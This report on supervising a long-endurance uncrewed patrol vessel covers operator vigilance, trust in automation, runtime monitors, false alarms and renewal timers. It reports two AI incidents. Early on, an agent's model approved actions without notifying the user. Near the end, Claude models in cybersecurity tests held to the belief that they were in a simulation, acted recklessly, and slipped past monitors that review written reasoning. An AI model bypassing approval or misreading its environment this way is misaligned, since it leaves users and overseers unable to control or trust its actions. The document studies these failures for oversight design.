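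In the updating rule, an unnoticed failure adds to c instead of f. If the patrol vessel is right 20% of the time and its operator notices a third of its mistakes, it will seem right about 73% of the time, and further experience of the same kind will not correct this estimate.

Software can also fail to report that a safeguard did not operate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined the permission settings of five commercial AI agents. With Claude set to "Needs approval", a language model sometimes approved actions in the user's place without notifying the user. The action in the example was harmless, creating an email draft, but a user who saw no request could easily conclude that the agent had done nothing that needed approval.

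Assumptions behind a plan can be lost in handovers between shifts, while the plan stays on the screen. With three watches a day, a 30-day patrol has 89 handovers. If each operator has a 95% chance of passing on a particular assumption by word of mouth, the assumption has about a 1% chance of reaching the last watch. At 99% per handover, the chance is still only 41%. These figures are hypothetical, and there is much less evidence on handovers than on the other steps, although the review of remote ship operation lists handover difficulties as a possible cause of accidents.

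### Vigilance on long watches

People are poor at watching for rare events. In Mackworth's experiments with a simulated radar display, detection accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* calls this one of the most robust findings in attention research. The effect might be weaker when supervising uncrewed vehicles, which is more varied than watching a single display.

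Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested this with 131 psychology students. Each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, the software marked objects it classified as enemy tanks in a photograph and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. The software was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

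The table shows how accuracy on this task changed compared with the first 15 minutes, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Minutes into the session | Software right 86.7% of the time | Software right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
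| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

After an early dip, the main decline came later than in laboratory vigilance tasks, and it was greater when the software was less reliable. Students also left more images unexamined after the first 45 minutes, and their reported engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations over the session. Accuracy declined much less on the easier task, counting symbols.

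The recovery in the last 15 minutes probably came from motivation, since the students could see on the map that the drones were close to the end of their routes. An operator on day 12 of a patrol has no such end in sight, except the end of each watch. The students were untrained, so the exact times may not apply to naval crews, who may also start their watch tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* notes that people who search seabed images for threats must first go out on the water to deploy and monitor the vehicles that collect the images.

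Distraction does not always cause failure. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues ran a four-hour simulation that needed an operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. Yet the second-best performer, who was distracted for nearly a third of the session, scored only 1% below the best by switching attention back to the task at intervals. This is encouraging for watches on which the system regularly needs input, but a failed planning assumption may not trigger any request for it.

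Staffing plans can make inattention unavoidable. Under one concept in the review of remote ship operation, a single operator supervises up to six ships in open water and inspects each for about 10 minutes an hour. A ship travelling at 10 knots would cover more than 8 nautical miles between inspections. Managers have no proven way to predict when a particular operator's attention will fail. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* reviewed studies that tried to do so for air traffic controllers and found none that had validated a predictive model on live operational data.

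### How quickly people revise their trust

Even an attentive operator may be slow to react when a system gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people made 30 chess decisions with AI advice. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20% of the time for the last 10.

In the ten decisions before the change, this group chose a good move 70% of the time. That fell to 21% in the next five decisions and recovered to 33% in the last five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the drop was not simply due to harder positions. A person who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 20%. Of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse individually, four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their previous level.

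People did begin to adapt within ten decisions, but the change was extremely obvious. Small declines are much harder to see. If the patrol vessel's reliability drops from 95% to 85%, it has a 40% chance of making no more than two mistakes in its next 20 choices, so even an operator who catches every mistake may notice nothing unusual.

Many people do not visibly revise their beliefs at all. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change. On average across all decisions, ratings moved about half as far as the updating rule implies, but the ratings that did change moved almost as far as the rule implies.

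Participants who never changed their rating of the AI were off from its true accuracy by an average of 0.295 at both the start and end of a task. Among those who did change their rating, the average error fell from 0.305 to 0.211. Some participants may have changed their minds without changing their ratings, because people round their answers or tire of adjusting a slider. Ratings were also less likely to change when the person already thought highly of the AI, as operators usually do after a long run of successes.

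These experiments measure trust in a machine, whereas misplaced confidence is a mistaken judgement about risk. An operator may know exactly how well the vessel avoids large ships and still misjudge the risk because they are unaware that small boats have arrived. Feedback after every decision would not correct this mistake, because it would describe the vessel's past choices and not the sea around it.

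### People who supervise AI agents

Field data on AI agents that write software show how supervision changes with experience. Such an agent carries out a multi-step task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, while a person watches or does something else. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published a study of the agent's users in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, interprets this gradual shift as a sign of accumulating trust.

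Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch generally and intervene occasionally instead of approving each step, which is different from simply paying less attention. The figures do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments. Some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked, and people who stay for hundreds of sessions are probably the ones the agent works well for.

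Independent data also show that users are active, but the results are less reassuring. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%, much less often than Anthropic had reported. Users interrupted or objected to the agent's work on half of their prompts. Even so, code written entirely by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The agent may not account for the whole difference, because the two kinds of code may come from different people and projects. But a vulnerability usually causes no visible problem when a program runs, so users see nothing to object to.

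The comparison with a distant patrol has limits. In the SWE-chat data, 99.9% of turns lasted less than 55 minutes, so users soon saw a result. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. These users see far more outcomes than the operators of a vessel that returns once a month.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, identifies them and can fire without human input while a crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, killing no one. We can learn little from the F-16 incident about the crews' trust in the Patriot,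 because the pilot made the decision to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the system's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found that the incidents resulted from a series of human and mechanical failures. The system had misclassified friendly aircraft, and its operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission.

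Crews contributed to the failure. In some of the incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and that person confirmed it against a track the system had misidentified. A later researcher attributed this to automation bias, "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Another concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is effectively fully automatic.

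Much of that trust came from the organisation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in using judgement. The Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War, although critics later disputed how many missiles it had hit. From all this, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question".

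The case fits two of the steps well. The crews relied on an earlier record of success, and they kept using habits suited to incoming missiles when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The case does not involve distance or a long mission, since the crews were beside their equipment and both shootdowns happened within two weeks of the start of the war. Misplaced confidence can therefore exist on the first day. Automation bias does not fully explain the shootdowns, because a sceptical crew with a few seconds to decide might also have fired.

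### Operators who trust too little

Wohleber and colleagues, however, found that students doing the tank task relied on the automation less as time passed, particularly when it was unreliable. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more to save effort. At first the students accepted its advice more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they accepted it less often than they should have. The researchers suggest that evaluating the advice was an additional task, which tired people stopped doing.

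Hobbs and colleagues report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust in it once they see it make a mistake. A pilot in one study thought that pilots would switch a system off if it made a single mistake. In other research, pilots turned off critical alarms that had sounded falsely too often.

In 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system, which has autonomous capabilities similar to the Patriot's, had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships and expected an attack. It seems more likely that they failed to take in the information than that they decided to distrust it, so the case is weak evidence of too little trust in automation, though it is sometimes cited as an example.

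Operators can still be overconfident despite these findings. People lose trust when they notice a failure but gain it when they miss one, as the experiment with near-perfect automation showed. In the drone simulation, the software was wrong on at least one image in eight, and the students could see the images for themselves. The patrol vessel's failures would be rarer, and its operators would not see most of them. They are therefore more likely to rely on the vessel too much than too little, unless it sends so many false alarms that they start ignoring them.

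Making operators more suspicious is therefore a poor general remedy. In an experiment on judging art that Liu reanalysed, 244 people saw misleading AI advice on five of 24 items, and their accuracy on those five fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it. But those who did best on these items tended to do worse on the 19 where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). Operators need to distinguish good advice from bad. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise says remedies should help people recognise when reliability is high or low and adjust to it.

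### Which remedies have measured effects

Training can improve people's judgement of themselves without improving their decisions. Liu reanalysed a study of 249 people who solved logic problems with AI help. Among participants who had misjudged their own performance, a tutorial reduced the error in self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14. But when the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed the share of correct final answers by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0). A short tutorial is not a naval training course, so this does not show that training is useless, but it does show that a buyer should test what operators do when the system fails as well as what they know about it.

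The evidence on displays is mixed. Liu cites work by Tatasciore and Loft (2025) in which people used automation more accurately when shown more about how it worked, while feedback on their trust added little. Biswas and colleagues discuss earlier research which found that showing an AI's confidence can calibrate people's trust but does not guarantee that the person and the AI perform better together. On a long mission, the displayed confidence may also stay high after conditions change, for example if the vessel calculates it on the assumption that no small boats are present and some then arrive.

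*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that decisions were more accurate when an AI assistant changed its behaviour in response to the user's current trust. This reduced over-reliance when trust was high and under-reliance when trust was low. But the assistant had to know the user's level of trust after each interaction, which is difficult to infer from behaviour alone. In all six cases of over-trust where Ding and colleagues observed a correction to the system's output, the correction reduced the over-trust, but they studied only 15 sessions with a chatbot. Correcting the output also requires someone to know that it is wrong.

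Scheduled reassessment is the remedy that best fits the problem, but it has the weakest direct evidence. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes measuring trust throughout a mission. If a robot's capabilities no longer suited the task, its team would deliberately lower their trust in it or take more control. The paper presents a framework and does not report how much reassessment reduces over-reliance.

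A reassessment can also become a formality. If people approve whatever a system proposes, the system has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in finance and recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends habituation tests, which show reviewers harmless but clearly wrong proposals and block them before they take effect.

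A navy could use the same test on the patrol vessel's operators. Supervisors would occasionally plant a report on the review screen that contradicts one of the ten assumptions, such as one of a cluster of small radar contacts in an area that should be empty. If an operator confirmed the assumptions anyway, the supervisors would learn, before a real fishing fleet arrives, that the check has stopped working.

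## How a system can detect that its planning assumptions no longer hold

Operators ashore cannot correct their trust in the patrol vessel until they learn that its surroundings have changed. Since nobody else is on the scene, much of the checking has to happen on board. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system and its surroundings are still within set limits.

### Comparing assumptions with measurements

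The question from Stumborg and colleagues about comparing assumptions with sensed conditions, and aborting an action if they differ, outlines such a monitor. An engineer could turn it into five steps:

1. Store each assumption before departure as a quantity with an allowed range, such as waves of 0 to 3 metres, along with the sensor that measures it and the maximum age of a reading.
2. Sense the current value of each quantity just before the action.
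3. Compare each value with its range, and mark the assumption as "holds", "fails" or, if there is no recent reading, "unknown".
4. Decide whether to act. The action goes ahead only if every assumption it depends on holds.
5. Report the reading, the range and the decision to the operators.

To work in practice, the study's question needs acceptable ranges and a rule for missing readings, neither of which it mentions. The sea never matches a forecast exactly, so a vessel that aborted at any difference would abort every mission. If the software treats a missing reading as a sign that an assumption holds, a broken sensor makes that assumption look true for the rest of the mission. If it treats a missing reading as a sign that the assumption has failed, spray on a camera lens can stop the vessel's work. A compromise is to rely on the last reading for a period that suits the quantity, perhaps an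 hour for wave height and a few minutes for the positions of nearby ships.

The table applies this to the patrol vessel's ten assumptions, with hypothetical ranges.

| Assumption | Stored range | What the vessel can measure | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Waves of 0–3 metres | Its own motion | A storm that is still a day away |
| Traffic | At most five ships within radar range | Radar contacts | Ships hidden by rain or high waves |
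| People | No boats under 15 metres long | Radar and camera images | Small wooden boats, which reflect radar poorly |
| Communications | Last acknowledged message under an hour old | Radio log | A working link that carries false commands |
| Positioning | Satellite position agrees with a second estimate | Radar bearings, speed and heading | A false signal that shifts the position slowly |
| Boundaries | Position inside the permitted area | Position on the stored chart | A legal claim made after departure |
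| Sensors | Radar and cameras show the same ships | Differences between the two | A fault that affects both |
| Machinery | Enough fuel to return, with a reserve | Fuel and engine gauges | Metal fatigue without symptoms |
| Operators | One vessel per operator | Nothing, unless the shore station reports it | An operator who is present but inattentive |
| Interference | No jamming or boarding | Radio noise, switches on hatches | An attacker who keeps every reading normal |

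When a reading is close to a limit, tiny fluctuations can keep changing a system's output. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give the example of a reading around 50% on a display that shows green above 50% and red otherwise. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm. For example, the system could treat its weather assumption as broken when waves reach 3 metres and as valid again only when they drop below 2.5 metres. Larwood and colleagues also suggest a safety margin around the expected operating envelope, such as designing the vessel for 4-metre waves if planners expect 3-metre waves. They warn that a system may have difficulty detecting the edge of its envelope, and that validating an envelope is still an open research problem.

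A system can compare a measurement with its limit correctly and still reach the wrong answer because the measurement is wrong. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines automated trucks that drive between freight hubs and must notice when they leave their operating envelope. For its safety argument to hold, the truck must classify each condition correctly, for example as heavy snowfall, and then correctly conclude that the envelope excludes it. The paper proposes tracking how often the truck misses snowfall after deployment. Similarly, the patrol vessel could apply its 3-metre rule correctly and still carry on in 4-metre waves because its motion sensor reads 2 metres.

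A system can check its planning assumptions just before it selects a ship to approach, because each selection happens at a distinct moment. Route keeping and collision avoidance run continuously, so they need checks at regular intervals. Some actions also take hours, and a storm can arrive before they finish. Stumborg and colleagues therefore also ask whether the system can predict that it will leave its operating envelope and tell the operator when this will happen, how likely it is and how severe it would be.

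### Three kinds of runtime monitor

The simplest monitors enforce limits on measured quantities, such as engine temperature, roll angle or distance to the nearest object. Engineers set these limits by analyzing what could cause harm. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), this approach works well when sensors can measure the relevant conditions and experts can write down the hazards.

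An operating-envelope monitor checks whether the system is still in the conditions for which its designers built it. Leaving the envelope does not necessarily cause harm, but performance may fall. The patrol vessel's envelope monitor would therefore trip in lower waves than a roll-angle limit would.

The third kind is an out-of-distribution detector, a statistical tool that learns what sensor data looked like during training and flags data that look different. Planners don't have to list the unfamiliar conditions in advance. For example, if the training images contained no sea ice, the detector may flag the first image of an ice floe.

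Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that an unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. One of their examples is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work equally well under black ceilings, but a detector may raise an alarm because of the colour. A dangerous situation can also look familiar, because things with very different meanings may share a shape and texture. For example, a fishing boat in distress can look much like one at work.

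Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a program that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. An envelope monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, an unfamiliar-input detector checked four image properties, including brightness and saturation, and a third monitor looked inside the program for signs of an error. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that had not appeared in training.

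| Monitor | Errors that got through, as a share of all images | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Share of rejected images that contained errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating envelope | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Signs of program error | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The three monitors together roughly halved the errors that got through, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows that the envelope and unfamiliar-input monitors did little better than chance at picking out errors, since 20% of randomly selected images would have contained errors. That is a harsh standard for an envelope monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the envelope even if the program can handle them. Still, Dario and colleagues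 conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

The unfamiliar-input detector caught many more errors when the change was large. It caught 96% of them in dense artificial fog, compared with 37% in light fog. In dense fog, however, it rejected about 95% of all images, including most of those the program had handled correctly. That may be acceptable if dense fog is rare. On a patrol, the arrival of the first boats of a fishing fleet would be a small change, so the detector might miss many of the resulting errors.

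### A detection score and its threshold

A statistical detector turns the difference between expected and actual data into a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, built such a detector for a humanoid robot. A model trained on simulated normal movement gives an expected value μᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each reading i, such as the angle of a joint. If the actual reading is xᵢ, its score is the negative log-likelihood

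ℓᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + ½ ln(2πσᵢ²).

The detector raises an alarm if, for any reading,

ℓᵢ > mᵢ + 5sᵢ,

where mᵢ is the highest score that reading reached during normal calibration runs and sᵢ is the standard deviation of its scores in those runs. A similar rule covers the average score across all readings, with 3 standard deviations instead of 5.

Suppose the patrol vessel's model predicts an engine temperature of 80°C with a spread of 2 degrees. A reading of 82°C scores 2.1, and 90°C scores 14.1. If the highest calibration score was 6 and the standard deviation was 1, the threshold is 11, so only the hotter reading sets off the alarm. In an engine whose temperature normally varied by 10 degrees, 90°C would score 3.7.

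Scoring readings separately matters because a fault often affects only a few of them, and averaging hides it. In simulations, Munn and colleagues found that using the largest individual score instead of the average was their most valuable design choice. The calibration runs matter just as much, because the effects of any fault already present during them become part of what counts as normal.

Munn and colleagues calibrated the detector on a real robot with three one-minute runs, then tested it on 15 normal runs and 63 abnormal ones, which included pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor failures. Combined with simple range limits, the detector caught 56 of the abnormal runs and raised a false alarm in one of the normal runs. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from below 1% to about 32% per run. The false alarm occurred in a 10-minute run, and a 30-day patrol is 4,320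 times as long, so even a low rate per run could produce many false alarms on a patrol.

### False alarms over a 30-day patrol

If the patrol vessel checks its surroundings once an hour, it makes 720 checks in 30 days. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, about 7.2 of them give a false alarm. Suppose that one real change occurs during the patrol and the monitor catches it with probability 0.9. The share of alarms that are real is then

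0.9 / (0.9 + 7.2) ≈ 11%.

A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of normal hours and detects 90% of real changes produces eight false alarms for every correct one, because real changes are so rare. If the vessel ran a separate monitor of this quality for each of its ten assumptions, it would get about 72 false alarms per patrol, more than two a day.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that a real change raises the average score by a fixed amount, chosen to match the 1% and 0.9 above.

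| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms per patrol | Chance of catching the change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 98% | 3% |
| 1% | 7.2 | 90% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.72 | 70% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.07 | 46% | 86% |

With the strictest threshold, operators could believe almost every alarm, but the system would miss more than half of all real changes. The best row depends on how much disruption an alarm causes and how much harm a missed change does. At a 1% rate, reacting to every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a real change is more than eight times the harm of a needless reaction. Asking an operator to look at a camera image could easily meet that condition, but ending the patrol might not.

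*RESCUE* (2026) tested this trade-off on robots whose software turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. It compared outcomes with and without an intervention across 1,562 task attempts and 128,340 alternative continuations. Monitors that scored well on conventional measures of detection and timing could still do more harm than good after accounting for false alarms, the rarity of failures and the drawbacks of intervening. The benefit also depended on which intervention was available, so a buyer can't judge a monitor's benefit by testing the detector alone.

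Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms will make operators distrust the system, and pilots have turned off alarms for that reason. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the rates of false alarms and misses are known and acceptable, and whether the system can be turned off if false alarms become too frequent. Turning off only the monitor would be a mistake, because operators would then take the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong.

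Repeated checks can partly replace a stricter threshold. The calculation assumes that the monitor has only one chance to detect the change, but a fishing fleet may stay for days. If the monitor raises an alarm only after two positive checks in a row, false alarms fall to about 0.07 per patrol, and the chance of detecting a lasting change within four checks is 97%. These figures assume that the checks are independent, but glare that looks like a boat at 3 p.m. may still look like one at 4 p.m., so the real improvement would be smaller. The method also doesn't help against dangers that develop within an hour.

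Hodge and colleagues argue that detectors should catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and gradual ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. Gradual changes are easier to detect in averages than in individual readings. Suppose an hourly reading shifts by half its standard deviation. A check on each reading with a 1% false-alarm rate would go off in 3.4% of hours instead of 1%, which few operators would notice. A check on the daily average with the same false-alarm rate would go off on 55% of days if the readings were independent. Some readings, such as wave heights, are similar from one hour to the next, so the true figure for them would be lower, but averaging would still help.

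### Measured performance on robots and vessels

The best results come from short, repetitive tasks. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 trials in which a real robot packed reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and triggered no false recoveries, and the robot recovered from 13 of the 15 detected failures. These results are encouraging for a packing station, but 40 trials are weak evidence of how a monitor would perform over 720 checks at sea.

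A failure monitor can achieve a high detection score for a trivial reason. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor called Sentinel detects over 97% of unknown failures across simulated and real robots. One part of Sentinel checks whether a robot's successive planned movements are consistent, and another uses a vision-language model to assess the task. *EgoOddball* (2026) audited Sentinel's published data by replacing its score with a clock that raised an alarm when an attempt lasted longer than 95% of the successful calibration attempts.

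The clock, which used only elapsed time, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.00. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without an alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. None of Sentinel's consistency or vision-language monitors was clearly better than the clock on any set of data, including one from a real robot pushing a chair. The audit was exploratory, but the clock did well because failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones. On a patrol of fixed length, elapsed time would not reveal that a fishing fleet had arrived. A navy that buys a monitor should therefore ask its supplier to compare it with a clock.

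Detectors of unfamiliar inputs do worse when used to predict failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared five of them on a robot control program that succeeded in 40.3% of its attempts. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.535 to 0.642 on tasks seen in training and from 0.551 to 0.704 on new ones. The method that did worst on familiar tasks did best on new ones, so a ranking from one set of conditions may not hold in another.

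There is less evidence from vessels. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) uses a digital twin, a model that imitates a particular vessel, to predict the vessel's next state and whether it will be abnormal. The aim is to warn a shipmaster before the abnormal state occurs. The method outperformed two alternative versions in most scenarios, but results varied with the vessel and noise in the data. The researchers still plan to test it on operational data from industrial vessels.

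*General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (Yang, Lembke and colleagues, 2023) studies a case closer to a long mission. It runs a detector on data from real glider deployments, in which shark strikes or fish attached to the hull can cause abnormal behaviour, and compares the results with the pilots' logs. A glider can transmit only part of its data when it surfaces, and the full record is available only after recovery. The paper therefore also simulates detection with the partial data, which is all a pilot has while there is still time to intervene. The patrol vessel has a better link, but operators ashore would likewise see only a selection of its data.

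### What monitors cannot detect

A system that checks only its stored assumptions can't detect that an assumption nobody stored is false. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. The same is true at sea. Hodge and colleagues describe a gap between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that specialists at a seminar in April 2024 called industry's poor and inconsistent specification of operating envelopes a critical issue.

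Suppose an undersea volcano covers part of the patrol area with floating pumice, which can clog the inlets for the engine's cooling water. None of the ten assumptions mentions pumice, so all ten still hold. A detector of unfamiliar images might flag the grey surface, and a limit on engine temperature would trip once the inlets began to clog. Catching problems that the written assumptions omit is the best reason to use several kinds of monitor. However, these two would miss the failure of an unwritten assumption if it affected neither the images nor the engine. One such assumption is that neighbouring states will tolerate the patrol.

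Some assumptions are written down, but no sensor can check them. In the runway experiment, the operating envelope required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the data contained no information on weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues could check only the aircraft's position and angle. The patrol vessel's assumption about operators has the same problem, because nothing on board can measure whether the person ashore is watching a second vessel. The planners should mark such assumptions as unmonitored and assign someone to confirm them. Otherwise, the monitor's report of "no failures" will seem to cover them.

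A monitor may also fail when its sensors fail. A radar that has stopped detecting ships shows an empty sea, which matches the traffic assumption. A false positioning signal can defeat the boundary check in the same way. Hodge and colleagues list some sensor faults that produce unfamiliar data, including blurred cameras, vibrating mounts and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. Faults that produce normal-looking data are more dangerous, and to find them a monitor needs a separate source, such as the identification signals that large ships broadcast. If a signal places a ship 5 nautical miles away and the radar shows nothing there, at least one of the two is wrong.

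### A mistaken assumption in software tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a planning assumption was false from the start. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests, and their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access when they were actually connected. In its 30 July report, Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. One incident dates from January, but the company did not find it until August.

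The models had evidence that their environment was not simulated, as they had assumed. According to Anthropic's assessment in September, one spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a replica, although most of the evidence suggested it was real. Another, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of that model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

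In July Anthropic attributed the models' conduct to a mistaken assumption that their surroundings were simulated. It now considers their reasoning biased towards that assumption and their conduct reckless, so the mistake is only part of the explanation. When it tested newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each test would have checked the connection without relying on the model's account.

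## Timers, geofences and rules for a lost control link

A runtime monitor has to classify the conditions around it and will sometimes get them wrong. Simpler triggers avoid this problem by reducing autonomy when elapsed time, position or radio silence passes a fixed limit, however calm or crowded the sea is. They cannot detect that a planning assumption has failed, but they limit how long or how far the patrol vessel can continue after one has.

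| Trigger | What the vessel stores | What it measures | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | A period, such as 72 hours, and the functions it covers | Time since an operator's last valid renewal | The period runs out |
| Geofence | Coordinates that outline the permitted area, and a safety margin | Its own position | The vessel comes within the margin of the outline |
| Lost-link rule | How long to wait without a signal from shore, and what to do then | Time since the last valid signal | The waiting time runs out |

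A timer counts from a person's decision, while a lost-link rule counts from the last link signal, which software on shore usually sends automatically. The link could therefore work perfectly for 30 days without anyone checking the vessel's assumptions.

### Timers

With a renewable timer, the operator authorises certain functions for a set period when the vessel departs. Before the period ends, the vessel sends its latest readings and requests a renewal. The operator checks the planning assumptions and sends an authenticated message that restarts the timer. If no message arrives, the functions stop. In their questions on command and control, Stumborg and colleagues ask about a similar safeguard, namely whether operators can make a system check in and wait for an acknowledgement before it takes further action.

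Clock drift is a minor concern. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is less than a minute off after 30 days. Restarts are more serious, because a computer that crashes every two days and starts counting from zero each time will never reach the end of a 72-hour period. A clock set by positioning satellites can also go wrong when someone interferes with their signals. Designers can guard against these faults by saving the expiry time in memory that survives a restart, and by treating the timer as expired if the time is missing or implausible.

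Renewals can fail even when the clock is right. If a storm cuts the satellite link when a renewal is due, the vessel loses functions that may be working properly. Letting operators renew at any time in the last 12 hours of a period would prevent most of these failures, since only an outage of 12 hours or more could then block the renewal. Operators who renew without checking anything are a bigger problem, because the timer then no longer limits anything.

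### Choosing the length of a timer

The ten-assumption model gives a first estimate of how long a timer should run. Suppose that every renewal is accurate, meaning that the operator finds each false assumption and changes the plan so that all ten hold again. With a timer of τ days, the average time the vessel spends on at least one false assumption in each period is

F(τ) = τ − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / λ.

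Here λ is the combined failure rate of the ten assumptions, about 0.1005 per day. The term after the minus sign is the average time before the first failure. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical 2% chance that the link is down whenever a renewal is due.

| Timer | Renewals in 30 days | Time on false assumptions, per period | Time on false assumptions, whole patrol | Chance that an outage blocks at least one renewal |
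|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 59 | 18 minutes | 18 hours | 70% |
| 1 day | 29 | 1.2 hours | 1.5 days | 44% |
| 3 days | 9 | 10 hours | 4.1 days | 17% |
| 7 days | 4 | 2.0 days | 8.1 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 0 | 20.5 days | 20.5 days | 0% |

These totals are lower than the earlier estimates for checks every day or every three days because they count hours, while the earlier estimates counted every day that ended with a false assumption.

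For short timers, F(τ) is close to λτ²/2. Halving the timer cuts the time on false assumptions to a quarter in each period, but there are twice as many periods, so the total for the patrol falls by half. The number of renewals doubles. Each renewal takes up an operator's time, requires a transmission that may reveal where the vessel is, and risks a needless shutdown if the link is down. If one renewal does harm k and one day on false assumptions does harm h, the best timer is roughly

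τ* = √(2k / λh).

The best timer is about a day and a half if a renewal does a tenth as much harm as a day of operating on false assumptions, and about 11 hours if it does a hundredth as much. The best timer grows with the square root of k, so a planner who misjudges k by a factor of four sets a timer that is off by only a factor of two. The approximation works for timers much shorter than ten days, the average time until the first assumption fails.

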